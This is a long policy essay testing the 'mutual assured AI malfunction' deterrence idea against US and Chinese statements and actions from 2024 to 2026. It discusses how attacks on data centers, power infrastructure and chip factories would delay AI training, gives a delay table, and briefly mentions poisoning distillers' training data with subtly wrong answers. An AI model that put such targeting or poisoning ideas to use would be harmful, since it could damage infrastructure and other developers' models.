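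Some data centers operate underground. Reuters mentions sites in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe, and in 2018 the Chinese company Tencent opened a data center in tunnels under a hill in Guizhou province. Such sites are generally much smaller than the campuses where developers train frontier models, so they don't refute the paper's claim about the largest data centers.

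Amazon has not left the Gulf. It says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and will update its Bahrain customers again in early 2027. Nothing it has published suggests that it will put any of its facilities underground.

### How much delay would an attack cause?

How long an attack delays training depends heavily on the layout of the data centers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run takes 90 days on five equal campuses, and an attacker destroys one on day 30. The remaining work would have taken 60 days with all five campuses. With four-fifths of the computing power, it takes 60 × 5/4 = 75 days, so the attack delays the run by 15 days.

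Now suppose the whole run takes place on one campus, which needs 180 days of repairs. If the developer has kept a copy of its progress elsewhere, it resumes where it stopped, and the delay is 180 days. If the only copies were in the building, it also loses the first 30 days of work.

The same arithmetic gives the delay for heavier attacks on the five-campus run, if every damaged campus returns to service 180 days after the attack.

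| Campuses lost, out of five | Days to finish the remaining work | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 90 |
| 4 | 204 | 144 |
| 5 | 240 | 180 |

To gain even three months, the attacker has to destroy three campuses in different parts of the country, which is hard to present as a limited measure.

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A 15-day delay would use up about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, and developers often miss their schedules by more than that even without an attack. A 180-day delay, which matches the six months in Delaney's forecast, would use up about 85 percent. If the lead were only four months, a 180-day delay would put China about two months ahead.

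These comparisons assume that the whole American lead depends on one project, but several American companies are close to the frontier. An attack on one would leave the others running, so the national delay might be only a few weeks. That would change if the government merged them into a single project. Such a "Manhattan Project" would therefore be the easiest American target, which supports the argument against one in "Superintelligence Strategy".

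The calculation also assumes that the developer can't rent other chips during repairs, which may make the single campus look worse than it is. But its 180-day repair time may be too short. AWS had not restored its Gulf regions 262 days after the first strike, and a delay of that length would exceed the average lead. Losing up to three of the five campuses delays the run by the same amount however long repairs take, because the run ends before the damaged sites return. The calculation also assumes that the attacker strikes only once, but Iran struck more than once.

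The least realistic assumption is that five distant campuses can train a model as efficiently as one. Google has trained across several data centers, but the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, and long distances slow that down. If the slowdown were 10 percent, the run would take 100 days even in peacetime. The developer would be adding ten days to guard against a 180-day delay, which would make sense only if it thought the chance of an attack during the run was above roughly 6 percent.

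Judging by what they build, few American or Chinese developers think the chance is nearly that high. The largest campuses, built or planned, still put about a gigawatt in one place. The UAE, which Iran had attacked, did decide to spread out its data centers.

### Riding out an attack

In April 2026, the month after the first Gulf strikes, Frelinger and Mueller published "AGI Rideout," a strategy for the United States to prepare more deliberately for trouble. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most things people can. In Cold War planning, riding out an attack meant surviving it with enough forces left to respond, so that nobody had to fire first for fear of losing everything.

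Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two main parts: making the whole system on which US AI depends more resilient, and developing ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons that US adversaries are likely to build. They want the country to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes and to keep its options open afterwards. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down. The danger they have in mind comes from the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

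Protecting data centers conflicts directly with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to leave AI projects vulnerable. If the United States spread its training over many protected sites, a Chinese threat to disable it would be much weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even rumors of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance has begun, and tempt it to strike before the defenses are finished. Supporters of resilience can reply that vulnerable targets also invite attack, and that an American government able to withstand an attack has less reason to respond in a panic.

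The two positions rest on different beliefs about what happens to the loser of the race. If the loser faces a strategic monopoly, resilience at home won't remove that threat, and it will look for a way to stop the winner. If the loser can find defenses against the winner's new weapons, as Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to do, neither government has much reason to bomb a data center. The Gulf attacks can't show which belief is right, but they offer narrower support for resilience. Customers who had copies of their data in other countries came through fairly well, and being vulnerable did not protect Amazon from Iran.

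A resilient system has to include more than data centers, because an attacker could also target the power plants and chip factories that supply them.

### Power supply

Backup generators protect a data center from short power cuts. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously and switch to their own supply. They kept running, and the event was harder on the grid operator, which had to handle the loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds. But generators need fuel deliveries, and few owners of a gigawatt campus would want to continue a training run on diesel for months.

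Large transformers are a more serious weakness. They stand in the open, many are built to order, and by 2024 American buyers were waiting two to four years for some types. In April 2013 unknown attackers with rifles disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and the utility needed almost a month to repair the substation. The utility avoided a large blackout by rerouting power, but a campus that depends on one dedicated substation might not be able to do that. Rifle fire would also be harder to trace to a foreign government than a missile. A state that wanted to cause a long delay might therefore find it more attractive than anything Iran used in the Gulf.

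A developer that installs gas turbines on site doesn't have to rely on the grid, but an attacker can target the turbines and their pipeline instead.

Ukraine's experience suggests that lasting damage to a national power system takes a sustained campaign. Russia began large-scale strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022, and for more than a year engineers restored much of what the strikes destroyed. In the spring of 2024, heavier attacks knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity. No government could do that to the United States or China except in a full-scale war, but a saboteur could stop a single data center campus without doing damage on that scale.

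### Chip factories

The manufacture of AI chips is even more concentrated than their use. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its best factories are in Taiwan. These factories depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. The factories cope well with accidents. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours. But if missiles destroyed the lithography machines, replacing them could take years.

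An attack on chip factories would be a poor way to stop a particular bid for dominance, though, because it would not affect chips already in use. A developer with a million chips could finish its training run and begin the next, and its lead might even grow as others ran short. The attack would work only against a project that still needed much more hardware, so the saboteur would have to act early, when it is hardest to tell whether the project is worth stopping.

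China would also hurt itself. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of the computing capacity available to Chinese developers consists of foreign chips or chips they rent abroad, and TSMC makes most of the good ones. The United States has a target less tied to its own chip supply, the factories that make Huawei's chips on the Chinese mainland. Destroying them would start a war, and Chinese developers would still have the foreign chips they already had.

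## Did Washington call China's AI program a threat that warranted sabotage?

The United States has skilled hackers and cruise missiles that could reach many Chinese data centers, but a threat of sabotage deters only if someone in authority might carry it out. Between 2024 and 2026, presidents and their officials usually described Chinese AI as a competitor to outpace, and sometimes as a danger to national security. They did not call for disabling a Chinese project in their main public strategies, orders and threat assessments, and the Americans who openly discussed doing so worked at think tanks.

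### Presidents and their agencies

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to help American developers guard against foreign spies. He argued that giving up the country's technological edge would greatly harm its security, which puts the memorandum on the second step of the scale, threat. The memorandum also has a classified annex that partly covers countering adversaries' use of AI. That could include plans to sabotage a training run or to jam a drone, so the annex's existence reveals little about whether Washington thought sabotage was warranted.

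Donald Trump, who took office in January 2025, dropped much of Biden's AI policy but kept the aim of staying ahead. His first AI order made it policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". Four days later, markets panicked over DeepSeek's R1, an unexpected Chinese advance. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that companies needed to concentrate on competing to win. He would probably have used stronger language if he had regarded Chinese progress as intolerable.

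The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Read literally, this is a bid of the kind that, according to MAIM, no great power would dare to make. But *Winning the Race* predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will win, set technical standards, and gain economic and military benefits. That sounds more like a market leader with a strong army than a state that can disarm its rivals. Most of the plan's proposals concern permits, electricity, exports and regulation.

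Two of the plan's proposals have some bearing on sabotage. Under the first, agencies would collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. Such intelligence gathering is the bottom rung of the escalation ladder. The second is to build military and intelligence data centers that can resist attacks by the most capable foreign states. The stated reason is that these sites will process some of the government's most sensitive data, so the main fear seems to have been theft.

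In November 2025 Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order called for a computing platform at the Department of Energy, where government scientists and their partners would train models and run AI agents for research in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It presents the mission as a way to speed up science and doesn't set out to build a system that could dominate other countries. It also compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, which makes it sound like the crash program for superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues had warned against. A foreign government might still worry about automated research on that scale.

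The intelligence agencies were more measured. In their 2025 threat assessment, they judged that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that it could compromise American infrastructure through cyberattacks, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The warning was about China's hackers, though, and the judgment on AI described only an ambition. Defense One noted in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) that the agencies increasingly discussed AI in strategic terms in their next assessment and pointed to its use in combat. Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented that assessment to the Senate with the directors of the CIA and the NSA (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Those two agencies would probably carry out much of any covert sabotage, and their directors would be unlikely to announce it at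 a public hearing.

The strongest remark came from Vice President JD Vance in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. Douthat asked about pausing AI development if it became dangerous. Vance replied that China might not pause too, and that Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This reaches the third step, since nobody would tolerate enslavement. But he gave this risk as a reason for the United States to keep developing AI, and he said nothing about stopping China.

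Trump took a similar position in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Shortly after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country would not slow down, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

| Speaker or document | Words | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | The country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" | Threat |
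| Threat assessment, March 2025 | China wants to be the "most influential AI power" | Competition |
| Vance, May 2025 | "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." | Intolerable threat |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "a race to achieve global dominance" | Competition |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | "a race for global technology dominance" | Competition |
| Threat assessment, March 2026 | China is "the most capable competitor" | Competition |
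| Trump, September 2026 | "not going to be putting on brakes" | Competition |

A few of these grades are debatable. For example, the Action Plan reaches the second step where it discusses denying chips to foreign adversaries. None of the statements comes close to the fourth step.

### The accusation of copying

The harshest official language was about distillation, or training on a rival model's answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told federal agencies in a memo of April 23, 2026, that mostly China-based actors were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. They used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.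 The government planned to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses, and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. In Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Uren doubted that these measures would scare China's laboratories.

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA followed with a joint advisory to the industry. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called the companies' methods "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies had sent American models millions of requests since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alone had allegedly copied from 18 models. It also lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to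 train R1 and a successor. xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1, so at least some of that copying must have gone into a later model.

The agencies thought China's government probably knew what the companies were doing. CyberScoop reported that they believed leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. American officials made a stronger charge against Volt Typhoon, the hackers in American utilities, whom they called state-sponsored.

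The advisory belongs on the second step because the agencies linked the copying to war. The NSA's announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, says better Chinese models strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies. The agencies also claimed distillation lets Chinese developers keep closing the gap without paying for all the research, computing power and electricity that a frontier model needs.

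If they are right, Washington had a much easier way to slow China than sabotage. American companies could close the copiers' accounts without risking a war. The agencies asked for similar measures, urging AI developers, cloud providers and services that resell access to models to watch for suspicious patterns and warn one another. A developer could go further and sabotage suspected copiers on a small scale, by feeding them subtly wrong answers that would corrupt their training data.

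Private analysts who wanted a tougher response still chose legal tools. Contributors to Just Security, a publication on national security law, proposed sanctions and a listing on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that American companies can't freely supply. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, is about sabotage by China. It recommends that the United States improve its defenses and share more intelligence with companies.

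### Congress and its advisers

Congressional leaders choose the 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and can't commit the government to anything. Its most prominent AI recommendation, made in November 2024, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but critics pointed out that the commission's long report offered little evidence of this.

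The commissioners treated Chinese AI as something to beat, and their language about acquiring AGI first suggests that they thought coming second would be dangerous. That position falls between the second and third steps. Their proposal is clearer evidence about MAIM's premise of restraint, because it asked the United States to bid openly for the lead and included no plan for responding if China tried to sabotage the effort. If fear of sabotage already governed the two countries, it had not influenced this commission, which Congress created to study China. Congress did not establish the program, so it is unknown how Beijing would have responded.

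Individual legislators used stronger language. In April 2025 the leaders of a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of DeepSeek, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, called the company's app a weapon in the party's arsenal, referring to espionage, censorship and stolen technology. In January, Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban most AI trade and joint research with China. Violators, who would have been mainly Americans, could have faced up to 20 years in prison for some offenses.

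Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, proposed something closer to a means of sabotage. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was preparing a bill to make AI chips report their location and to prevent them from starting without a proper export license. Blocking unlicensed chips from starting is still a trade control. But a government that could also switch off chips already in use could stop a training run without hacking into the data center, and Chinese customers would have had reason to wonder whether the United States would disable licensed chips too.

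In the annual defense law for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study how AI might develop, including toward AGI, and what rival militaries were doing with it. Some members evidently took AGI seriously as a military matter. But studying a rival's program is an early step in deciding how to respond, and the response could just as easily be a bigger American program as a plan of attack.

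### Selling the rival better chips

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the chip controls a few weeks before they began in October 2022. He said Washington used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Biden's officials then tightened the controls several times, and in December 2024 they extended them to the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

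These controls are the best evidence that Washington saw Chinese AI as more than an ordinary competitor. They cost American companies billions of dollars in sales and annoyed allies whose own companies had to comply, which a government seldom accepts just to win a commercial race.

Trump's policy was less consistent. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier rules, and in July it said it would allow them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which does between six and seven times as many calculations per second as the H20. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

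On the same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China, including the H200, which the president was offering to sell. "The country that controls AI technology will control the future," said Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney there.

Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so filling those orders would have more than doubled the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated were in China. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rules capped Nvidia's shipments to China at half the volume it sold to American customers, required an independent laboratory to test the chips first, and made buyers promise not to put them to military use. Trump also kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of the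 deal.

Early deliveries fell far short of the orders. In late February, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the US government had approved small amounts for customers in China, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them. She did not know whether China would let the chips in. Beijing's reluctance to buy doesn't change what the offer showed about Washington. In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still listed whether to restrict China's access to cutting-edge chips at all as an open question (CNAS, 2026).

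The H200 decision fits poorly with the premise of intolerance. A government that would sabotage a rival to stop it from catching up wouldn't normally sell it equipment that helps it do so. Supporters argued that the sale made Chinese dominance less likely, because Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia's chips would depend on an American supplier and Huawei would earn less money to improve its own. This argument is coherent, but it is about market share over many years. Someone who expected an intelligence recursion soon would worry much more about how many chips China had when the recursion began.

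### Are export controls a substitute for sabotage?

Export controls and sabotage can both delay a Chinese project. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Nobody knows how much of China's average lag of seven months came from the controls. If they caused even half of it, they sustained for years a delay more than half as long as the six months that Delaney treats as the measure of successful sabotage.

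So the controls count as slowing a rival by means short of sabotage, and by 2025 they were Washington's main way of doing so. But they are weak evidence for MAIM because, unlike a deterrent, they applied whether or not China was making a bid for dominance. A Chinese leader who gave up all interest in superintelligence would still have been unable to buy the best chips, so the controls gave him no reason for restraint. They also did not affect the chips that China already had.

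The law also treats export controls and sabotage very differently. A state may generally decide what its companies sell abroad, and it announces its decision publicly. Wrecking a foreign company's equipment violates the sovereignty of that company's country and could start a conflict.

The boundary is less clear in enforcement. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers that they suspected would end up in China. Agents who can hide a tracker in a server could also hide something more harmful. But the reported purpose was to catch smugglers, and Reuters did not suggest that anyone had tampered with the chips.

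The export controls may partly explain why officials said so little about sabotage. A government that can slow its rival with regulation has less need to threaten anything worse, however alarmed it is. The officials' silence is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that Washington tolerated China's AI program than it would be if Washington had no other way to slow it. The sale of H200s, however, suggests tolerance, because it relaxed the controls without adding a harsher measure.

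### What Jacob Stokes proposed

Think tanks discussed military action more freely. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) described a debate about AGI in which proposals ranged from a Manhattan Project to a policy of military preemption, modeled on nuclear deterrence, to stop anyone from building it. In August, Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama White House, examined the options in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Newspapers and websites in several countries soon reported that a former White House official wanted to bomb Chinese data centers.

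Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is about to. He makes no forecast of his own, although TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he considers it inevitable. He works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He discusses sabotage as an option for a country that has fallen behind, which could use infiltrators or cyberattacks against "the leading state's AGI systems", as TechRadar quotes him. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because governments already accept hacking to some extent as conduct short of war.

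His last option is to bomb data centers. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he writes that conventional missiles and bombs could destroy them and that this option "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He includes strikes before or after China finishes building AGI. He warns that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed and could lead to a general war.

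He makes nine recommendations in his summary, and none is for the United States to attack anything. The closest is for officials to rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also wants Washington to track the progress of frontier systems and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. At an event a week after publication, he said that the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

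Stokes stops just short of the fourth step. He doesn't claim that a Chinese AGI project would warrant sabotage, but he wants the government to decide in advance whether and when it would. He is also less certain than Hendrycks and colleagues about the stakes. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He describes China's interest in AGI as growing but mixed, and thinks AGI may never become as central a goal there as it is in Silicon Valley.

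His proposal is not government policy or the official view of CNAS, the think tank that published it, which takes no institutional positions (CNAS, 2025). No American official seems to have responded to it publicly. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington watchdog group, called the idea of striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". In China, *Military strikes on China's data centers?* in the Global Times warned that extreme ideas could pass from think tanks into official policy.

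That does happen, but Stokes's advice suggests that it had not happened yet. He was telling agencies to begin work that they should have finished long before if MAIM was already in force in early 2025. He no longer works in government, so he might not know of secret plans, or he might know and keep quiet. Still, a China specialist with his background wrote as if no one had settled the basic questions of which facilities to hit, with which weapons, and on what evidence.

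Stokes had to imagine a surprise breakthrough that put China ahead in AI to make an attack on China a realistic option. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The United States had no such disadvantage between 2024 and 2026. China was usually several months behind, and US officials had little need to threaten sabotage to keep it there. Their calm is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if China took the lead.

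## Did Beijing call the US AI program a threat that warranted sabotage?

China trailed the United States in AI from 2024 to 2026, so it had the stronger motive for sabotage. Delaney's forecast depends on whether Beijing expects an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. If Chinese leaders expected that in 2025, they might have shown it when they spoke about American AI. The main public statements by leaders and ministries up to mid-September 2026 show little sign of it. In most of them, officials complained that Washington was keeping China from the technology. The harshest statement came from the minister in charge of China's spies, and it reached only the second step of the scale, threat.

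### Xi Jinping and Li Qiang on losing control

CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that in June 2026 President Xi Jinping explicitly warned of a "loss of control" of AI. This may refer to a speech he gave in January to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership. A party journal published the speech on May 31. According to the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline, Xi told officials to prepare for new risks such as technology running out of control, lapses in ethics and misuse of data. The speech covered future industries, including quantum technology, fusion power and 6G, and only one clause of it contained the warning.

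On June 24 Premier Li Qiang told a business conference in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology and ethical lapses" were increasingly prominent, according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). He repeated Xi's phrase almost word for word, which suggests an agreed formula more than sudden alarm. Neither man blamed the United States, and both concluded that governments should regulate AI better. A leader who feared that an American system might escape its makers' control could instead have treated that risk as a reason to sabotage it.

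Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, the first time he had attended its opening. He said AI should stay under human control at all times and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", in the English of Xinhua's report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the Chinese text, which Xinhua quoted two days later, he also objected to countries placing their own security above that of others. He was almost certainly thinking of American chip controls.

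This principle would also rule out preventive sabotage, because a state that wrecks a foreign training run to protect itself puts its own security first. But Beijing could also use the principle against the United States. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia argued that NATO was making itself safer at Russia's expense, and China could one day make the same complaint about an American superintelligence project. Xi came closest to that complaint when he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). The remark belongs on the first step, competition, because he offered cooperation as the alternative and did not threaten any country that developed AI alone.

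### Governance initiatives

Li Qiang had presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference on July 26, 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan to achieve unchallenged technological dominance, so Beijing had a good occasion to object if it found that goal intolerable. The Chinese plan's 13 points cover topics including computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, testing, and ways for countries to share information about threats. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. However, Chinese officials had probably drafted most of their plan before they saw the American one, so the contrast between the two is weaker evidence of Beijing's reaction than the dates suggest.

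The plan built on an initiative China announced in October 2023. The initiative's Chinese text, which the security website Anquan Neican reproduces, gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also calls for major powers in particular to be careful with military AI. Beijing wrote the equal-rights clause to protect itself and its partners from American restrictions, but it also covers American developers.

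On July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Hürriyet Daily News lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. The organization will be based in Shanghai. Xi presented it as an answer to appeals from developing countries and promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to United Daily News' *習近平出席WAIC* (2026).

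A month later, Washington reportedly planned to warn signatories of a rival American statement not to join incompatible initiatives. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that countries could choose their own partners and that China opposed "bloc confrontation on AI" (Sajid, 2026). The two governments were competing here for customers and influence over rules. An international organization takes years to become useful, so founding one suggests that Beijing expected the contest to last. But founding one takes few resources, and a government could do so while preparing for something worse.

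### What the ministries objected to

The Commerce Ministry issued the most combative statement on September 9, 2026, the day after American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. A ministry spokesperson called the accusation baseless and said that companies everywhere used distillation, including American companies, which had extensively distilled Chinese models. The statement ended with the warning that "China will resolutely take countermeasures," as translated in the National Law Review (2026).

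China warned that it would act if the United States used the fight against distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. When China issued the statement, American agencies had only published an advisory, so the condition was not clearly met. An American breakthrough would not have met it. MAIM instead requires a threat to act if the United States tries to dominate AI.

The ministry didn't specify the countermeasures, but its usual tools are economic. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, the metals that chip factories and many weapons depend on. The ministry would review exports case by case if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended the controls the next month, after Trump and Xi met. The controls were China's nearest equivalent to the American chip controls, and they show that Beijing also had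 a lawful, public way to slow a rival.

In the same September statement, the ministry complained that American AI companies put broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements. So it wanted Chinese customers to have more access to American models. That fits poorly with a belief that those models are instruments of a coming American monopoly that China must stop, although another ministry could still want to sabotage them.

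The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she hadn't read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that she did not respond to the allegations against individual companies.

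A few days later the ministry faced a question much closer to the subject of MAIM. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development worldwide. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and wrote that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. When asked about the essay on September 14, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

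Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, and Amodei, an influential American, was proposing to impose one on China. Guo could have said that China would never accept it, but he chose words that belong on the first step. However, spokesmen in Beijing give stock answers to most questions, and the ministry had little reason to threaten the United States in reply to the head of a company.

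One Chinese agency did raise the possibility of sabotage, but with China as the target. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China had hidden "backdoors". The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location. It also claimed experts had revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Remote shutdown would let American officials sabotage Chinese AI projects, as MAIM assumes they can.

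The agency's concern therefore falls under the second step. The agency may have exaggerated the danger to help Huawei sell more chips, and Chinese officials did discourage companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks. Fear of remote shutdown, if genuine, made Beijing want its own chips, but nothing suggests that it made Beijing want a less ambitious AI program.

### The minister of state security

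Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, the agency that would probably organize much of any covert sabotage. On September 13, 2026, an internet policy magazine published his essay on AI and national security. *中國國安部長警告*, an article in the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, describes the essay as Beijing's highest-level and most detailed account yet of AI's security risks.

Chen called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, in the English translation by Cowhig (2026), a blogger who translates Chinese official texts. He went on to list six risks:

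1. Hostile forces could use faked videos and automated accounts to spread rumors, which would directly threaten China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather Chinese data, and careless Chinese users send sensitive information abroad.
4. Certain countries use their advantages in AI theory, models and computing power to keep others from the technology.
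5. Laws and ethical rules can't keep up with AI at home.
6. AI is changing warfare, as the American and Israeli war with Iran had demonstrated.

For the second risk, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Chinese financial site JRJ quotes him as saying that hacking had entered a stage of "AI against AI", in which some countries and organizations could find software flaws in bulk, link them into attacks automatically and endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen is the minister best placed to judge these systems, and his statement clearly reaches the second step because it concerns specific American models.

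Chen's first risk was propaganda that anyone could make with tools already on sale, not a superintelligence that would give the United States dominance over China. He described it as a direct threat to political security, meaning the party's hold on power. The party treats political security as the foundation of all other security, so this is about the worst threat a Chinese official can describe. But his ministry uses alarming language freely. Other posts by Cowhig cover its 2024 warnings about foreigners stealing hybrid seeds and collecting weather data.

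*中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that he also called for better monitoring and early warning, quick repair of security gaps, research on chips and software, more data centers in the west of China, stronger laws and more international cooperation. All of these measures are defensive or competitive. A spy chief would hardly announce a sabotage plan in a magazine, so the absence of one is weaker evidence than the dangers he chose to list.

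Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that the essay made plain that China regards foreign AI models as a direct threat, according to World Journal. The newspaper also likens Chen's warning to drawing a red line before talks with the United States. That line concerns what China would refuse to give up, which is control over its data and its political security. Chen named no American act that would lead China to disable an American project, so the warning does not set the kind of red line that MAIM requires.

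### State media on the bombing of data centers

In a September 4, 2026 editorial about Jacob Stokes's CNAS report, the Global Times called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and said that the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration" and that China would not let "this fantasy" succeed.

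This was a warning against attacking China, and it hinted at retaliation, as nuclear deterrence does. The newspaper did not suggest that China would respond by disabling American AI, or claim that China had a right to strike American data centers if the United States came close to AGI. It predicted that the global digital order would collapse once "any country's" supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. Applied consistently, that argument would also rule out attacks on the campuses in Texas and Tennessee.

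The Global Times editorial objects to military force, so a Chinese official could agree with every word and still approve of hackers sabotaging an American training run. Chinese hackers had also already spent years inside the networks of American utilities, so we can't infer what the state will do from the newspaper's principles about power grids.

The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and its editors know what they may print. But it is a nationalist tabloid that is often more aggressive than China's diplomats, and its editorials can't commit the government. A warning in the People's Daily carries more weight. In December 1978, the People's Daily warned Vietnam that China's forbearance had limits, and Chinese troops invaded less than two months later. An editorial in the Global Times's English edition is better evidence of what Beijing is content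 for foreigners to read than of government policy. It is useful mainly because the newspaper is so hostile and often makes threats, yet it didn't threaten American AI projects.

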